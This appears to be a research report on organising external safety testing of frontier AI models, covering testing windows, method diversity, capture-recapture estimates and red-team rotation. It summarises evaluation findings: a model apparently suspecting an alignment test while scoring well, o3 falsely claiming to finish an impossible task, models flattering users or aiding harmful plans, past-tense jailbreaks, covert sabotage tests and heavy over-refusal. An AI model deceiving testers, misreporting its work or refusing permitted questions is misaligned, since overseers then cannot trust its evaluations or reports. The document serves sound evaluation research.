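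Governments can lengthen testing by asking for reviews to happen one after another. Kelly reports, citing *Politico*, that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their September models from UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. Two 20-day reviews take 20 business days if they run at the same time and 40 if they run in sequence. At September's pace, Anthropic would release at least two more models in 40 days.

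### Staff, exposure and a model that changes

Developers also need staff to answer testers' questions, keep the access working and oversee the security arrangements. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may have few employees with this experience, and that they may be busy. Under the Code, testers should also get engineering support, including help finding software bugs and refusals that lower a model's scores. Hacking tests now need live monitoring as well, so their cost rises with each day of testing. A dedicated liaison and standard terms would save some of the work, mainly the initial negotiation.

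A longer test also exposes more of the tester's own material. The Code forbids developers to store or analyse testers' inputs and outputs without permission. OpenAI said in the survey that it would keep no data on request where technically feasible, which it said isn't always the case before a release. A biology tester who sends private questions for four weeks may therefore leave many more on the developer's servers than one who sends them for a week. If the questions later reach the training data, the test no longer works for any model trained on them.

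A model can change during a long testing window because developers keep training and adjusting it until shortly before release. Charnock and colleagues warn that after 20 business days, the version testers received may be too different from the one the public gets. In UK AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview appeared about a month after the first and completed a practice network that no model had finished before. A tester who had spent that month on the older version would have measured its hacking ability more precisely, but the result would have been too low for the newer version.

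Even with a short window, evaluators may test a version that differs from the released model. METR received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before the model came out. SecureBio finished testing two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 on 9 April, two weeks before OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) appeared on 23 April. OpenAI could act on the findings in those two weeks, but the model could also change.

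### Finding the time elsewhere

Developers can give outsiders more time with little or no delay to the release by having them work alongside the developer's own testers. If internal testing takes three weeks, a four-week outside window that opens on the same day delays the launch by one week at most. Several outside teams can also work at once. But the outsiders have to start before the developer's results are ready to share, and the developer may change the model to fix a problem that one side finds while the other is still testing it. Simultaneous testing also needs the most staff and computing power just before a launch, when both are probably scarcest.

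Access to earlier checkpoints would let testers start time-consuming preparation sooner. A team could build its practice network, debug its tools and write its training exercises using a version from six weeks before release, then rerun all the exercises on the final candidate in a few days. Most of this preparation would still be useful even if the model changed substantially.

The findings carry over less well. OpenAI reran attacks from earlier testing periods to make sure that GPT-6 Astra resisted them. This is a sensible way to check old problems, but it can't reveal an ability that the model acquired in its last weeks of training. A developer could borrow the Code's rule for similar models and accept the early findings whenever the final version scores no higher on quick benchmarks. That would catch the kind of jump that UK AISI saw in Mythos Preview, but it would miss an ability like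 M's, because M's benchmark scores would look ordinary. The developer also has to protect each checkpoint it shares outside its own teams.

Testing after release can run as long as needed without delaying the launch. Testers examine the version people are using, and OpenAI lets them publish their results without its approval, which it doesn't allow for results from the pre-release period. But the public already has the model. Ticong (2026) notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that a later review can still find problems, but UK AISI loses the period before launch when Anthropic could change the safeguards. The institute's earlier findings had led to such changes.

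For some closed models, post-release testing is a reasonable substitute for testing before release, because the developer can still fix or withdraw the model, but it is a poor substitute when the model's weights are public.

The results of a long test also go out of date quickly. A 20-day test that began on the day Fable 5.1 came out would have ended on 29 September, a week after Opus 5.5 replaced it as Anthropic's newest model. The results would still matter to everyone who kept using Fable 5.1.

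### One long window or four?

More time mostly helps individual testers find what they missed. In the first example, the four careless testers would probably have corrected their mistakes with another week. If no prompt brings out M's ability, even a year of prompting would not have helped the four careful testers.

Short testing windows do cause some shared misses, though. If a model can break into a network only with 100 million tokens, every tester who stops at 10 million will miss that ability, however skilled they are. Testers will also all miss a danger that shows up only in a test nobody had time to build.

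In the earlier calculation, all API testers missed 30% of dangers. Suppose that a third of these, or 10% of all dangers, could be found with just a long testing window, and that a tester with a long window would still miss a seventh of them, the same share as for ordinary dangers. Nobody has measured either figure.

| Four API testers | Chance that all miss | Weight of an all-clear |
|---|---|---|
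| All have short windows | 30.0% | 1.74 bits |
| One has a long window | 21.5% | 2.22 bits |
| Two have long windows | 20.2% | 2.30 bits |
| All have long windows | 20.0% | 2.32 bits |

Almost all the gain comes from the first long window. The second adds a little and the other two almost nothing, though each still takes staff time from both the developer and the tester. If short windows cause none of the misses that testers share, even the first long window adds almost nothing.

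The long window should probably go to a tester who can fine-tune. In the earlier example, one tester with deeper access found 60% of the shared misses and brought the four testers' joint miss rate down to 12%. If a deadline halves what this tester finds (a guess based loosely on the blue team's trouble with Oak), the joint rate is 21%. Giving this tester enough time to finish would then gain about 0.8 bits, compared with 0.5 bits from giving an API tester a long window.

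There is still a case for a minimum testing window, because three working days are too few to repair a broken test and push testers towards the same public benchmarks. Giving everyone two weeks, and one or two testers six weeks or more starting on an early checkpoint, would probably find more than giving everyone 20 business days. Evaluators who work inside a developer for months go further in this direction. The mixed schedule would take a similar amount of staff time. With four testers, giving two of them 10 business days and the other two 30 uses 80 days in total, the same as giving all four 20.

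The Code may not allow a company to give half of its outside evaluators 10 days. It says each evaluator should have adequate time, so the company would have to argue that those evaluators' tests were among the minority that need less than 20 days. That argument is plausible for a team rerunning an automated set of questions it has used on ten earlier models, but much harder to make for a team looking for a kind of danger that nobody has tested for before.

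## Do testers given different methods find different things?

Even with plenty of time, testers can all end up trying the same prompts. Under the third proposal, whoever coordinates the testing gives each team its own method. One team might run agent tasks, long jobs that the model works through with tools. Another might study the model's internals. A third might run a human trial, in which volunteers attempt a dangerous task, some with the model and others with only a search engine, and the researchers compare how far each group gets. A fourth might check the developer's own tests for mistakes and overlooked dangers.

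The agent team would see M fail to take over a pump controller, and the human trial would probably find that M doesn't help people do it. But the team studying internals might notice that M recognises this make of controller, and the team examining the developer's work might learn that the training data included thousands of manuals for it. Neither finding would prove anything, but together they would be a reason to fine-tune M on controller exercises and test it again.

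Different methods don't help if they share the same limits. The four careful testers used different methods on M, but all of them worked through the API. According to the theory of deliberately different methods, a second method helps most when it works well on the problems the first method handles poorly.

OpenAI already divides outside work in a similar way, into independent tests, reviews of its own methods (as with gpt-oss), and probing by subject experts. The experts use the model themselves, then rate in a survey how much it would help someone like them compared with a novice.

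Evaluators can also draw different conclusions from the same runs, depending on whether they read the model's reasoning. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release or cause the company to make it unlearn what it knew. The model still answered correctly, so a team that only marked the answers would have found nothing wrong. Apollo also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of the samples it found at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test, versus 0% in the comparison runs. The good score could mean that GPT-5.5 doesn't deliberately underperform, or that it noticed the test.

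### Two companies test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's released models. Both worked through public APIs, and each relaxed some of its filters for the other. Their access was therefore roughly equal, though each company knew its own models better.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic's main tool was an AI agent that played the user and invented scenarios from 250 short instructions. It held more than a thousand long conversations, which another copy of Claude scored. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful plans, such as attacking a sporting event, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with flattery,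 and all the models sometimes encouraged simulated users with delusional beliefs.

OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 put the developer's instructions above the user's, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts, or schemed. The models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in the tests for made-up facts. They were also vulnerable to jailbreaks that put a harmful request in the past tense, such as asking how people used to do it.

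When the tests measured similar things, the results partly agreed. Both companies found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse than o3. One company used long invented conversations, and the other used a fixed set of forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. Two methods this different are unlikely to have the same flaw, so their agreement is better evidence than two runs of either test.

Elsewhere, each company found things that the other hadn't looked for. Anthropic's tests covered whistleblowing and quasi-spiritual talk, while OpenAI's covered made-up facts. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, and that the unusual topics were useful mainly for checking that its models behave well outside the areas it normally tests. A company has reasons to say this, but if it is true, the exchange confirmed more known problems than it revealed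 new ones.

Small differences in method also changed which model looked safer. OpenAI told models to act as a maths tutor who never gives away the answer, then tried to persuade them to reveal it. The two best models, o3 and Sonnet 4 with its reasoning switched off, failed on different prompts. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or pity but often believed claims that the rules had just changed, while o3 showed the opposite pattern. A tester who tried only one of these kinds of argument would have ranked the two models differently from a tester who tried only the other.

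Anthropic got conflicting results from its own tools. In the long conversations, o3 was much harder to misuse than GPT-4o and often did as well as Anthropic's best models or better. Bowman and colleagues then tried a second agent, which chose its own topics and made many short attempts, mostly of a single turn. Against this agent, o3 did no better than the Claude models. o3 may resist misuse better in long conversations than against repeated short attempts, but the second agent also ran on a different model and used a different scoring scheme, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference.

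### Tests made for one's own models

Both companies warned against exact comparisons, and their reasons show how much results can depend on the tester's set-up. Anthropic built its text-based set-up for Claude and didn't use OpenAI's dedicated way of calling tools. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool errors in about 6% of all conversations, usually by saying they would use a tool and then stopping. In another test, models had to do an ordinary job while secretly doing a harmful one. The Claude models succeeded at subtle sabotage far more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to their own infrastructure, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns.

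OpenAI had the same problem in reverse. Its red team had found many of its test prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, then reused them on Claude. A prompt that works on GPT-4o may fail on Claude for reasons unrelated to how safe Claude is, and the set didn't include the prompts that would work on Claude. On the jailbreak test, the Claude models at first seemed slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. After reading a large selection of errors by hand, OpenAI concluded that most of the gap came from the automatic grader, which often marked a polite redirection as a failure to refuse. Such errors affected all the models, but they affected the Claude models more.

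A company that relies on tests it made for its own models is likely to miss faults that none of its earlier models had. The exchange mildly supports bringing in teams with other habits. However, nobody assigned the companies different methods to compare, and because nobody knows all of the models' faults, there is no way to tell how many both companies missed.

### One baseline, several settings

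A network of government AI institutes instead kept the models fixed and varied the set-up. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes the network's first exercise, in which members compared their approaches on a single open model. The second, in early 2025, explored whether results change with the language of the test. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* concludes from these two exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

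*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third and largest exercise, which the network first published in July 2025. For the part on hacking, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the same baseline on two open models, E and F. They used 79 hacking exercises from Intercode and 40 harder ones from Cybench, with ten attempts at each. Each institute then changed different settings and kept the rest fixed.

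The choice of exercises mattered most. Model E succeeded in about two thirds of its attempts on Intercode and about a tenth on Cybench, so a team given only Intercode and a team given only Cybench would have written very different reports about the same model. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing a tool made a significant difference. When a tool was missing, the models often ran its commands through another. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt Model E's performance but left Model F's about the same. Model E's average score on Intercode was about 39% lower at the highest temperature than at the lowest, even though it tried more than twice as many different actions.

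These results may not hold for stronger models, which have improved a good deal with much higher token limits in UK AISI's tests. The results still suggest that a coordinator gains little by giving four teams the same exercises and a different style of prompt each.

In the other part of the exercise, led by Singapore, two models acted as agents on tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information, in nine languages. People and two other models separately judged what the agents did. One model judge disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the people counted this as a failure because the agent had already started, but some of the model judges passed it. In most languages the model judges were more lenient than the people, though in Mandarin both were stricter.

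People also disagreed with one another, for instance over whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. So even when every team has watched the same behaviour, changing who marks it can change the results a great deal, without necessarily making them better.

### Twenty-nine answers to one question

The best-known evidence on how much teams differ comes from outside AI. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones.

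The teams chose their own statistical methods and used 21 different combinations of control variables. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, with players with dark skin more likely to get red cards, and nine did not. Estimates of the odds of a red card for players with dark skin, compared with players with light skin, ranged from 11% lower to almost three times as high, with a median of 31% higher (odds ratios of 0.89 to 2.93, median 1.31). The teams' expertise, their prior beliefs and the quality ratings that analysts gave one another's work did not explain much of the spread.

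For AI testing, this shows that competent teams can reach different conclusions even with the same access and data, so if two testers disagree about a model, neither has necessarily made a mistake. It also suggests that a single team's margin of error is too narrow, because it doesn't account for the other reasonable choices the team could have made.

The study can't show that different methods find more dangers. The 29 teams all estimated the same number, and nobody knows its true value, so a wide spread doesn't show whether the typical estimate was close. The teams also chose their own methods. Most importantly, they all used the same data. If the data had left out something important, every team would have lacked it, and the spread would have looked much the same. Similarly, 29 analysts given the transcripts of M's failed attacks might disagree about how close M came to succeeding, but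 none would find a successful attack.

AI testers usually produce their own data by writing different tasks and running them separately, so their results should vary more than the football analysts' did. Some of the extra variation could come from one team seeing a danger that the others can't.

### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between two teams' findings gives a rough estimate of how much remains unfound. Ecologists estimate fish populations with a similar method called capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

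Suppose team A finds 20 problems in a model, team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team A found 10 of B's 15, or two thirds. If A is equally good at finding everything else, its 20 problems are two thirds of the total, so there are about 30. The two lists together contain 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different problems, which leaves about 5 unfound. In general, the estimated total is

(number A found) × (number B found) / (number both found)

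If the lists have only 3 problems in common, A found a fifth of B's, and the estimated total rises to 100. The teams have found 32 of them, so about 68 remain. Such a small overlap makes the estimate unstable. With 4 problems in common the estimate would be 75, and with 2 it would be 150.

A single judgement about whether two findings are the same problem can cause a change that large. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 realised that a programming task was impossible but claimed to have completed it. Anthropic's tests found what Bowman and colleagues call "self-serving hallucinations" in the same model. These could be two problems or one tendency to make convenient false claims.

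The estimate is reliable only if A found about the same share of B's findings as of all the problems. If both teams find the same problems easy, B's list will be mostly problems that A was also likely to find, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The table uses the invented miss rates from the earlier example to show by how much. In it, a model has 100 dangers. The two API testers can't find 30 of them, and each finds six in seven of the other 70. The specialist, who examines the model's internals, finds 60% of those 30 but only 30% of the other 70.

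| Pair of testers | Each finds | Both find | Estimated total | Estimated unfound | Really unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two who each find 60%, independently | 60 and 60 | 36 | 100 | 16 | 16 |
| Two API testers | 60 and 60 | 51 | 70 | 1 | 31 |
| API tester and specialist | 60 and 39 | 18 | 130 | 49 | 19 |

The two API testers would conclude from their overlap that they had found nearly everything, even though 31 dangers remained unfound. Their estimate of 70 is exactly the number of dangers that API testers can reach, but a developer cares about the total. The developer could still use the estimate to judge whether more testers of the same kind are worth hiring.

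With the specialist, the estimate of unfound dangers is far too high instead of too low, because the two testers are good at different things and their lists overlap little. The developer would be needlessly worried, even though this pair leaves fewer dangers unfound than any other except the independent pair, which nobody has managed to produce. A small overlap between different teams therefore isn't necessarily a reason for alarm, and a large overlap is only weak reassurance if the teams are similar.

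False alarms also inflate the estimated total, because a problem that doesn't exist will usually be on only one list. Teams would have to check each other's findings before counting.

### Is it the model or the method?

The main objection to assigning testers different methods is that it makes their results hard to compare. If one team reports that a model finishes 60% of its hacking tasks and another reports 20%, the difference might come from the tasks, the tools or the scoring. A regulator can't use either figure to decide whether this model is more dangerous than the previous one if a different team tested the previous model on different tasks.

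The objection is weaker when testers are looking for a danger than when they are measuring a quantity. If a team gets M to take over a pump controller and can show how, nobody needs another team's score to know that M can do it. Bowman and colleagues take this view of Anthropic's tests for blackmail and similar behaviour, which they think are best used to prove that models will sometimes do such things, not to measure how misaligned each model is. If a team finds no danger, the result is harder to interpret, because the model might be safe or the team's tools might have been broken.

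One reply is that every team should also run a small common set of tests. If the teams that reported 60% and 20% both score about 45% on 40 common tasks, their set-ups are probably comparable and the gap comes from their own tasks. If the second team scores much lower on the common tasks too, either its set-up is weak or the first team marks too generously. Until someone finds out which, the second team's all-clears elsewhere deserve less trust.

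The network's shared baseline worked reasonably well for this. Because the institutes started from the same set-up, they could tell that Model E's decline came from temperature. Anthropic and OpenAI had no common baseline for most of their tests and had to guess from transcripts which differences were real. In its account of the network's later work on good practice, UK AISI also stresses comparability, both in the settings used to run a model and in how teams score the results.

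A small set of shared tasks can detect only large faults. If two equally good teams run 40 tasks once each and the model succeeds half the time, luck alone can easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points between their results, assuming each attempt is independent. Running each task ten times reduces that gap to about 7 points. Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, so repeated runs are worth the computing time.

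Shared tests can also have faults that mislead every team in the same way. One Intercode task told the model to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file's real name was "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to this mistake. Another task needed a file from the internet that the test machines couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. Every team that used these tasks would have underrated the models, and their agreement would have made the result look reliable. Public tasks are also likely to end up in training data, which inflates scores.

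OpenAI now asks those who test its models' abilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent, and not only through a stripped-down interface, which sets a minimum standard for the tools. It also found that GPT-5.5 did better on its practice networks when the software around the model condensed earlier work during long tasks, so a shared set-up without this feature would have understated what the model could do. OpenAI therefore recommends fixed tasks, scoring and budgets for comparing models, and the strongest credible set-up for finding out what one model can do. Common tests serve for comparison, but finding out what one model can do calls for each team's own methods, so a team should be free to drop the common tools once it has finished the common tests.

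A common test of agent tasks doesn't suit every method. A team that reads activations or runs a human trial has no hacking score to compare, and its results on agent tasks would mostly measure its skill at work it doesn't normally do. Such a team could perhaps be tested instead on a model with a planted fault, such as the AuditBench models, to see whether it can find anything at all.

The common set seems worth having if it stays small. It could take each team a day of a week-long window, so four teams would lose four working days on their own methods. They could avoid most of this by running the set on an older, well-understood model before their access begins, then repeating a few tasks on the new one. METR did something related when it enlarged its collection of tasks and changed its testing software, retesting models under the new set-up so that old and new figures would stay comparable.

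### What dividing the work costs

Each of the four methods needs different support from the developer. An agent team mainly needs API access with generous limits, while a team studying internals needs activations and someone who can explain the model's design. A reviewer of the developer's tests needs transcripts, internal documents and time with the staff who ran them. A human trial needs volunteers, ethical review and probably weeks or months, and it can't start until the model is close to final. Each method also needs its own security controls, and an engineer who can support one may not be able to support another.

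The companies had mixed experiences with much simpler arrangements. OpenAI found the exchange of tests fairly straightforward to run but wanted more standard tools. Anthropic thought that coordinating closely with another developer took a lot of organising, and expects such projects to remain a small part of its testing. It suggests publishing tests so that others can run them on their own. That takes much less work, but it makes teams more alike because everyone can download the same tests.

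Dividing the work can also leave gaps. If the agent team covers hacking, the human trial covers biology, and the internals team covers scheming, the developer can point to three methods and three teams, but only one team has looked for each danger. If that team forgot to switch off a filter, nobody else is in a position to notice.

Errors can also survive in written results. The institutes in the joint exercise split up the analysis of their hacking tests. The full report states that higher temperatures hurt Model E's performance and left Model F's largely unaffected, whereas UK AISI's summary states the reverse. One of the two presumably has the labels swapped. The mistake does little harm here, but a similar one in a report on a dangerous ability could lead a developer to restrict the wrong model.

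A coordinator with four teams and four dangers could instead assign each team two dangers, so that two different methods cover each danger. Each team would then have half as much time per danger, which could be a serious loss for teams that must build something first. Some methods also don't suit some dangers. A human trial can measure how much a model helps people make a weapon, but it provides little evidence about what the model would do on its own initiative. If there are too few teams to put two on every danger, a second team should probably go to the dangers where a miss would do the most harm.

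## Does rotating red teams find more than keeping the same one?

Unlike giving teams different methods within one round of testing, rotation changes the team between rounds. For example, a developer whose red team has attacked its last three models hires other people to attack the fourth, hoping they will try things the old team never thought of.

### When a team runs out of ideas

People who attack a system usually start with the ideas they think most likely to work, so their later ideas tend to be worse. Suppose a red team finds 20 weaknesses in its first week with a model, 10 in its second and 5 in its third. If its finds keep halving, it will find about 40 in total however long it stays, and a fourth week would add only two or three. A new team would add far more if it found 12 others in its first week.

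When a red team finds fewer new weaknesses over time, it may have run out of ideas, or the model may have few weaknesses left. The team's log looks the same either way. Comparing it with a second team's list helps to distinguish these explanations, as long as the same weaknesses aren't easy for both teams to find.

A new team also starts without knowing the model's quirks. Its tools may not work with the developer's systems, and it may spend days rediscovering what the old team knew. It would have to redo slow preparation that a returning team would already have done, the kind the blue team never finished for Oak.

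This example uses invented numbers to compare the two effects. Team A tests a model with 100 weaknesses through the API and finds 60. Of the 40 it misses, 30 are impossible to find through the API, and Team A overlooks the other ten because of its habits. The developer fixes the 60. The next model inherits the 40 that Team A missed and has 50 new weaknesses in the same proportions.

Team A again finds 60% of the 50 new weaknesses, or 30, and misses the same ten old ones. Team B, which is new and slower, finds only half of the new ones, or 25, but also about seven of the ten that A keeps missing, for a total of about 32, slightly more than A. If the next model had 100 new weaknesses, A would find 60 and B only about 57. Rotation therefore works best when models change little between releases, because the old team's blind spots then matter more than its experience.

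Both teams working on the model with 50 new weaknesses would together find about 41 of them, if their oversights are otherwise unrelated. Neither arrangement helps with weaknesses that no API tester can find, such as M's ability to take over a pump controller.

### Why bug hunters move on

Many software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* traces these schemes to Netscape in 1995 and lists Google, Intel, Facebook and Microsoft among the companies that run them. Researchers join and leave as they like, so the schemes give some idea of what happens when the people looking for flaws keep changing.

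Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?*, used bug bounty data to revisit the programmer Eric Raymond's saying that any flaw is easy for someone if enough people look. They found that a researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme falls quickly. Companies therefore gain from enrolling as many researchers as possible, since a larger crowd has a wider range of expertise. Researchers have strong reasons to switch to newly launched programmes, where the easy flaws haven't been found yet.

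The falling chance of success is consistent with researchers running out of ideas, but money also explains part of the pattern. A bounty usually goes only to the first person who reports a flaw, so a bigger crowd lowers what each member can expect to earn. Someone who leaves may still have ideas but expect to earn more elsewhere. Maillart and colleagues doubt that companies could raise rewards enough to make up for the falling odds. A red team on a fixed fee doesn't have this reason to leave and might keep working on hard problems for weeks. Because researchers choose when to leave, the data can't cleanly separate those who ran out of ideas from those who expected to earn more elsewhere.

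The researchers who switch also benefit from a fresh target, even if they bring no fresh ideas. Each new AI model is partly a fresh target, so a standing red team gets some of that benefit without replacing anyone. The study supports adding people more than replacing them, because a growing crowd can keep its old members. The overall value of bounties remains hard to measure, according to *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021).

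### What banks and company auditors have to do

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires certain financial companies to undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which testers attack live systems the way real criminals would. Under Article 26, companies that use their own staff as testers must hire outside testers every three tests (European Union, 2022). According to FMA's *DORA*, a guide from the Austrian financial regulator, critical companies are expected to run such a test every three years, so those using their own staff might bring in outsiders only once in nine years.

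A company can't meet the rule by adding one outsider to its own team, since later rules from the European Union (2025) count a mixed team as internal. But the rule limits only how long a company can rely on its own staff. It doesn't require the company to replace one outside firm with another, which weakens it as a precedent for rotation.

The same rules let a company that can't find fully qualified testers hire others if it manages the added risk. Finding new testers is evidently hard even in an established industry. Entry requirements can also keep newcomers out. Mondaq's *Revisiting the ECB's rules for selecting service providers for cyber resilience testing* describes older European Central Bank rules that called for firms supplying threat intelligence to provide references from earlier tests of this kind.

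The active phase of a bank's red-team test lasts at least 12 weeks, according to DORA TLPT's unofficial guide, *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*. A new team that needs a week to learn the bank's systems therefore loses at most a twelfth of its testing time. Many AI testers get only about a week in total, so a new team that took as long to learn a model would have no time left to test it.

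Company auditing provides much more evidence on rotation. US rules require the partner in charge of a listed company's audit to change every five years, but the firm can stay. In the EU, listed companies, banks and insurers must change firms after ten years. FM magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014) explains that the limit can rise to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or to 24 if two firms share the audit.

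Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, studied key audit matters, the issues that auditors single out in their reports as needing the most attention. Both compulsory and voluntary changes of audit firm brought a fresh look to these matters, while changing only the partner had much less effect. Federsel attributes this to audit firms standardising their work and replacing partners gradually, which limits a new partner's influence. By analogy, sending different staff from the same testing organisation to the next release would change the testing less than a developer might hope. However, new auditors may report different issues without catching more errors.

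The evidence against auditor rotation concerns the start of an engagement. Among Dutch listed companies between 2012 and 2016, first-year audits were more likely to contain errors, and audit firms' discounts to win large clients may have made this worse. If a developer changed all its red teams at every release, every test would be like a first-year audit. Florio's *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* covers 128 studies from 2000 to 2022, but Federsel still calls the literature on rotation inconclusive.

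The EU also wanted rotation to make auditors more independent and reduce the dominance of the four largest firms. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* explains why the market could stay concentrated. Frequent changes give small firms more chances to bid, but they also favour firms with the resources to keep winning new clients. AI testing could have the same problem if only large organisations have the resources to keep applying.

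*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) suggests that auditors chosen by the company they audit may be lenient so that they are chosen again. A fixed term removes that motive, at least with the current client, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing lenient auditors every time.

### AI red teams that came back

There appears to be no controlled comparison of a returning AI red team with a new one, and no published measure of how much successive teams' findings overlap. The evidence is scattered across open competitions and developers' own reports, so a comparison may have been overlooked. Most of the available evidence comes from teams that returned.

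CAISI and UK AISI worked with Anthropic for about a year on its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block attempts to get harmful answers from a model. They tested several versions before and after release. Anthropic concludes in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that sustained work lets outside teams build deep expertise and find more complex weaknesses than they would in a single evaluation. One finding led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single vulnerability. The testers also turned an earlier, weaker attack into an effective one, which a new team could not have done without being given the earlier attack.

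This is the developer's own account. It gives no counts, and Anthropic had no new team for comparison. The testers also had exceptional access, including unprotected versions of the models and live scores from the filters, so their familiarity may not fully explain their results. Anthropic also values newcomers, saying that public bug bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams find subtler problems.

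The same team can also change its method. *ASTRA* (2025) describes an automated red-teaming system for AI coding assistants. Its makers competed in successive rounds of a tournament and redesigned their approach between two of them. After the redesign, the share of successful attacks rose from 22% to over 90% against one defending team, but fell by about 20% against another, on a different task. The defenders may have changed between rounds too, and a success rate doesn't show how many different weaknesses the attackers found.

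A new red team may not find new problems if the developer gives it the same instructions as the last one. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from an open request to make the model behave badly to a single named risk with a list of subcategories. Feffer and colleagues argue that such instructions limit the harms an exercise can find.

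They then had a language model attack five open models 22,500 times, changing only its instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm and less often when they defined harm explicitly. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both worked better than those in between. Because the attacker was a model and the experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how varied they were, it can't show how much new instructions would widen a human team's search. But rewriting instructions costs almost nothing, so a developer could try it before replacing anyone.

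*Security practices in AI development* (2025) warns that repeating a red-teaming exercise may not widen its coverage if the developer recruits the team in the same way. It notes that crowdworkers tend to test the easiest weaknesses and that most of the experts come from universities and AI companies. A second team from the same laboratories may have read the same papers as the first.

Rotation also makes releases harder to compare, since a new team's lower success rate could mean better filters or worse attackers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such success rates measure safety at all. Automated testing has the same problem. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) points out that a change in the failures observed may reflect an improved model, an outdated attack generator or a different detector. Developers can ease the problem by saving the old team's attacks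 and rerunning them, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

The missing comparison wouldn't be very expensive to run. For one release, a developer could give a returning team and a new one the same access, brief and number of days, keep their results apart, and count what each found that the other missed and what both found. It would also have to record how the teams differed. The checklist in *Audit Cards* (2025) covers much of this, including the testers' familiarity with the technology, how much time they spent and whether the developer had paid them before. A test on one release would mostly show how those two teams compare, so the developer would have to repeat it with other teams.

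### Three ways to rotate

The table compares ways of staffing six releases with three red teams per release. At Anthropic's pace over the summer of 2026, six releases take about four months. The comparison is based on teams of six people, and on guesses that a new team takes 15 days of the developer's staff time to vet, sign up and instruct, and a returning team takes three.

| Arrangement | Teams to vet | Developer's staff time | People who learn confidential details | Longest stay |
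|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same three teams | 3 | 90 days | 18 | Six releases |
| Replace all three at each release | 18 | 270 days | 108 | One release |
| Replace one of the three at each release | 8 | 150 days | 48 | Three releases |
| Keep two and add a different newcomer each time | 8 | 150 days | 48 | Six releases |

Full rotation is hard to defend. It triples the developer's staff time, spreads confidential details among six times as many people, and leaves no evaluator who has seen the previous model. It also requires 18 qualified teams, which probably don't exist. Brundage and colleagues want a broad pool of auditors instead of a "small set of repeat auditors", partly to encourage different methods, but they also describe the pool of experts as small. If developers all rotated through the same few teams, they would mostly swap teams with one another. Each team would soon know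 the secrets of several competitors, a concern Brundage and colleagues note about shared auditors.

The last two arrangements cost the same on these assumptions, but they spread knowledge differently. If one of three teams leaves at each release, every team becomes experienced and then leaves, still knowing about weaknesses the developer hasn't fixed, even if the developer closes its accounts. All 48 people in that arrangement would need the full documentation to do the job well. With two standing teams, the developer can give the filter designs and the list of known weaknesses to those 12 people and let the newcomers work through an ordinary API. Vetting the newcomers would then probably take less than 15 days.

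Replacing one team at a time prevents any team from staying long enough to grow stale or too friendly with the developer. Two permanent teams could become both, and the newcomer would only partly offset the staleness because it is always a beginner. A developer with little money could keep one permanent team and add one newcomer for each release. Over six releases, it would vet seven teams and brief 42 people, but only two teams would test each model.

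Keeping two teams and adding a newcomer seems the best starting point, because red-teaming windows are short and experience is hard to rebuild. The newcomer should come from a different organisation, and preferably a different line of work, since changing the people within one firm did so little in auditing. It should also start without the standing teams' notes, because a team that first reads a list of known weaknesses may look for more of the same. Anthropic found that sharing documentation kept testers from searching blindly, so the newcomer could receive at least part of the list halfway through its window.

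The developer could then use the newcomers' results to decide when to change the standing teams. If newcomers repeatedly find serious weaknesses that a standing team missed over several releases, the developer should replace that team. If newcomers find nothing new over several releases, hiring another one with API access is probably a poor use of money, and the developer could instead spend it on fine-tuning access for an existing team.

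## Can independent elicitation research raise the limit testers share?

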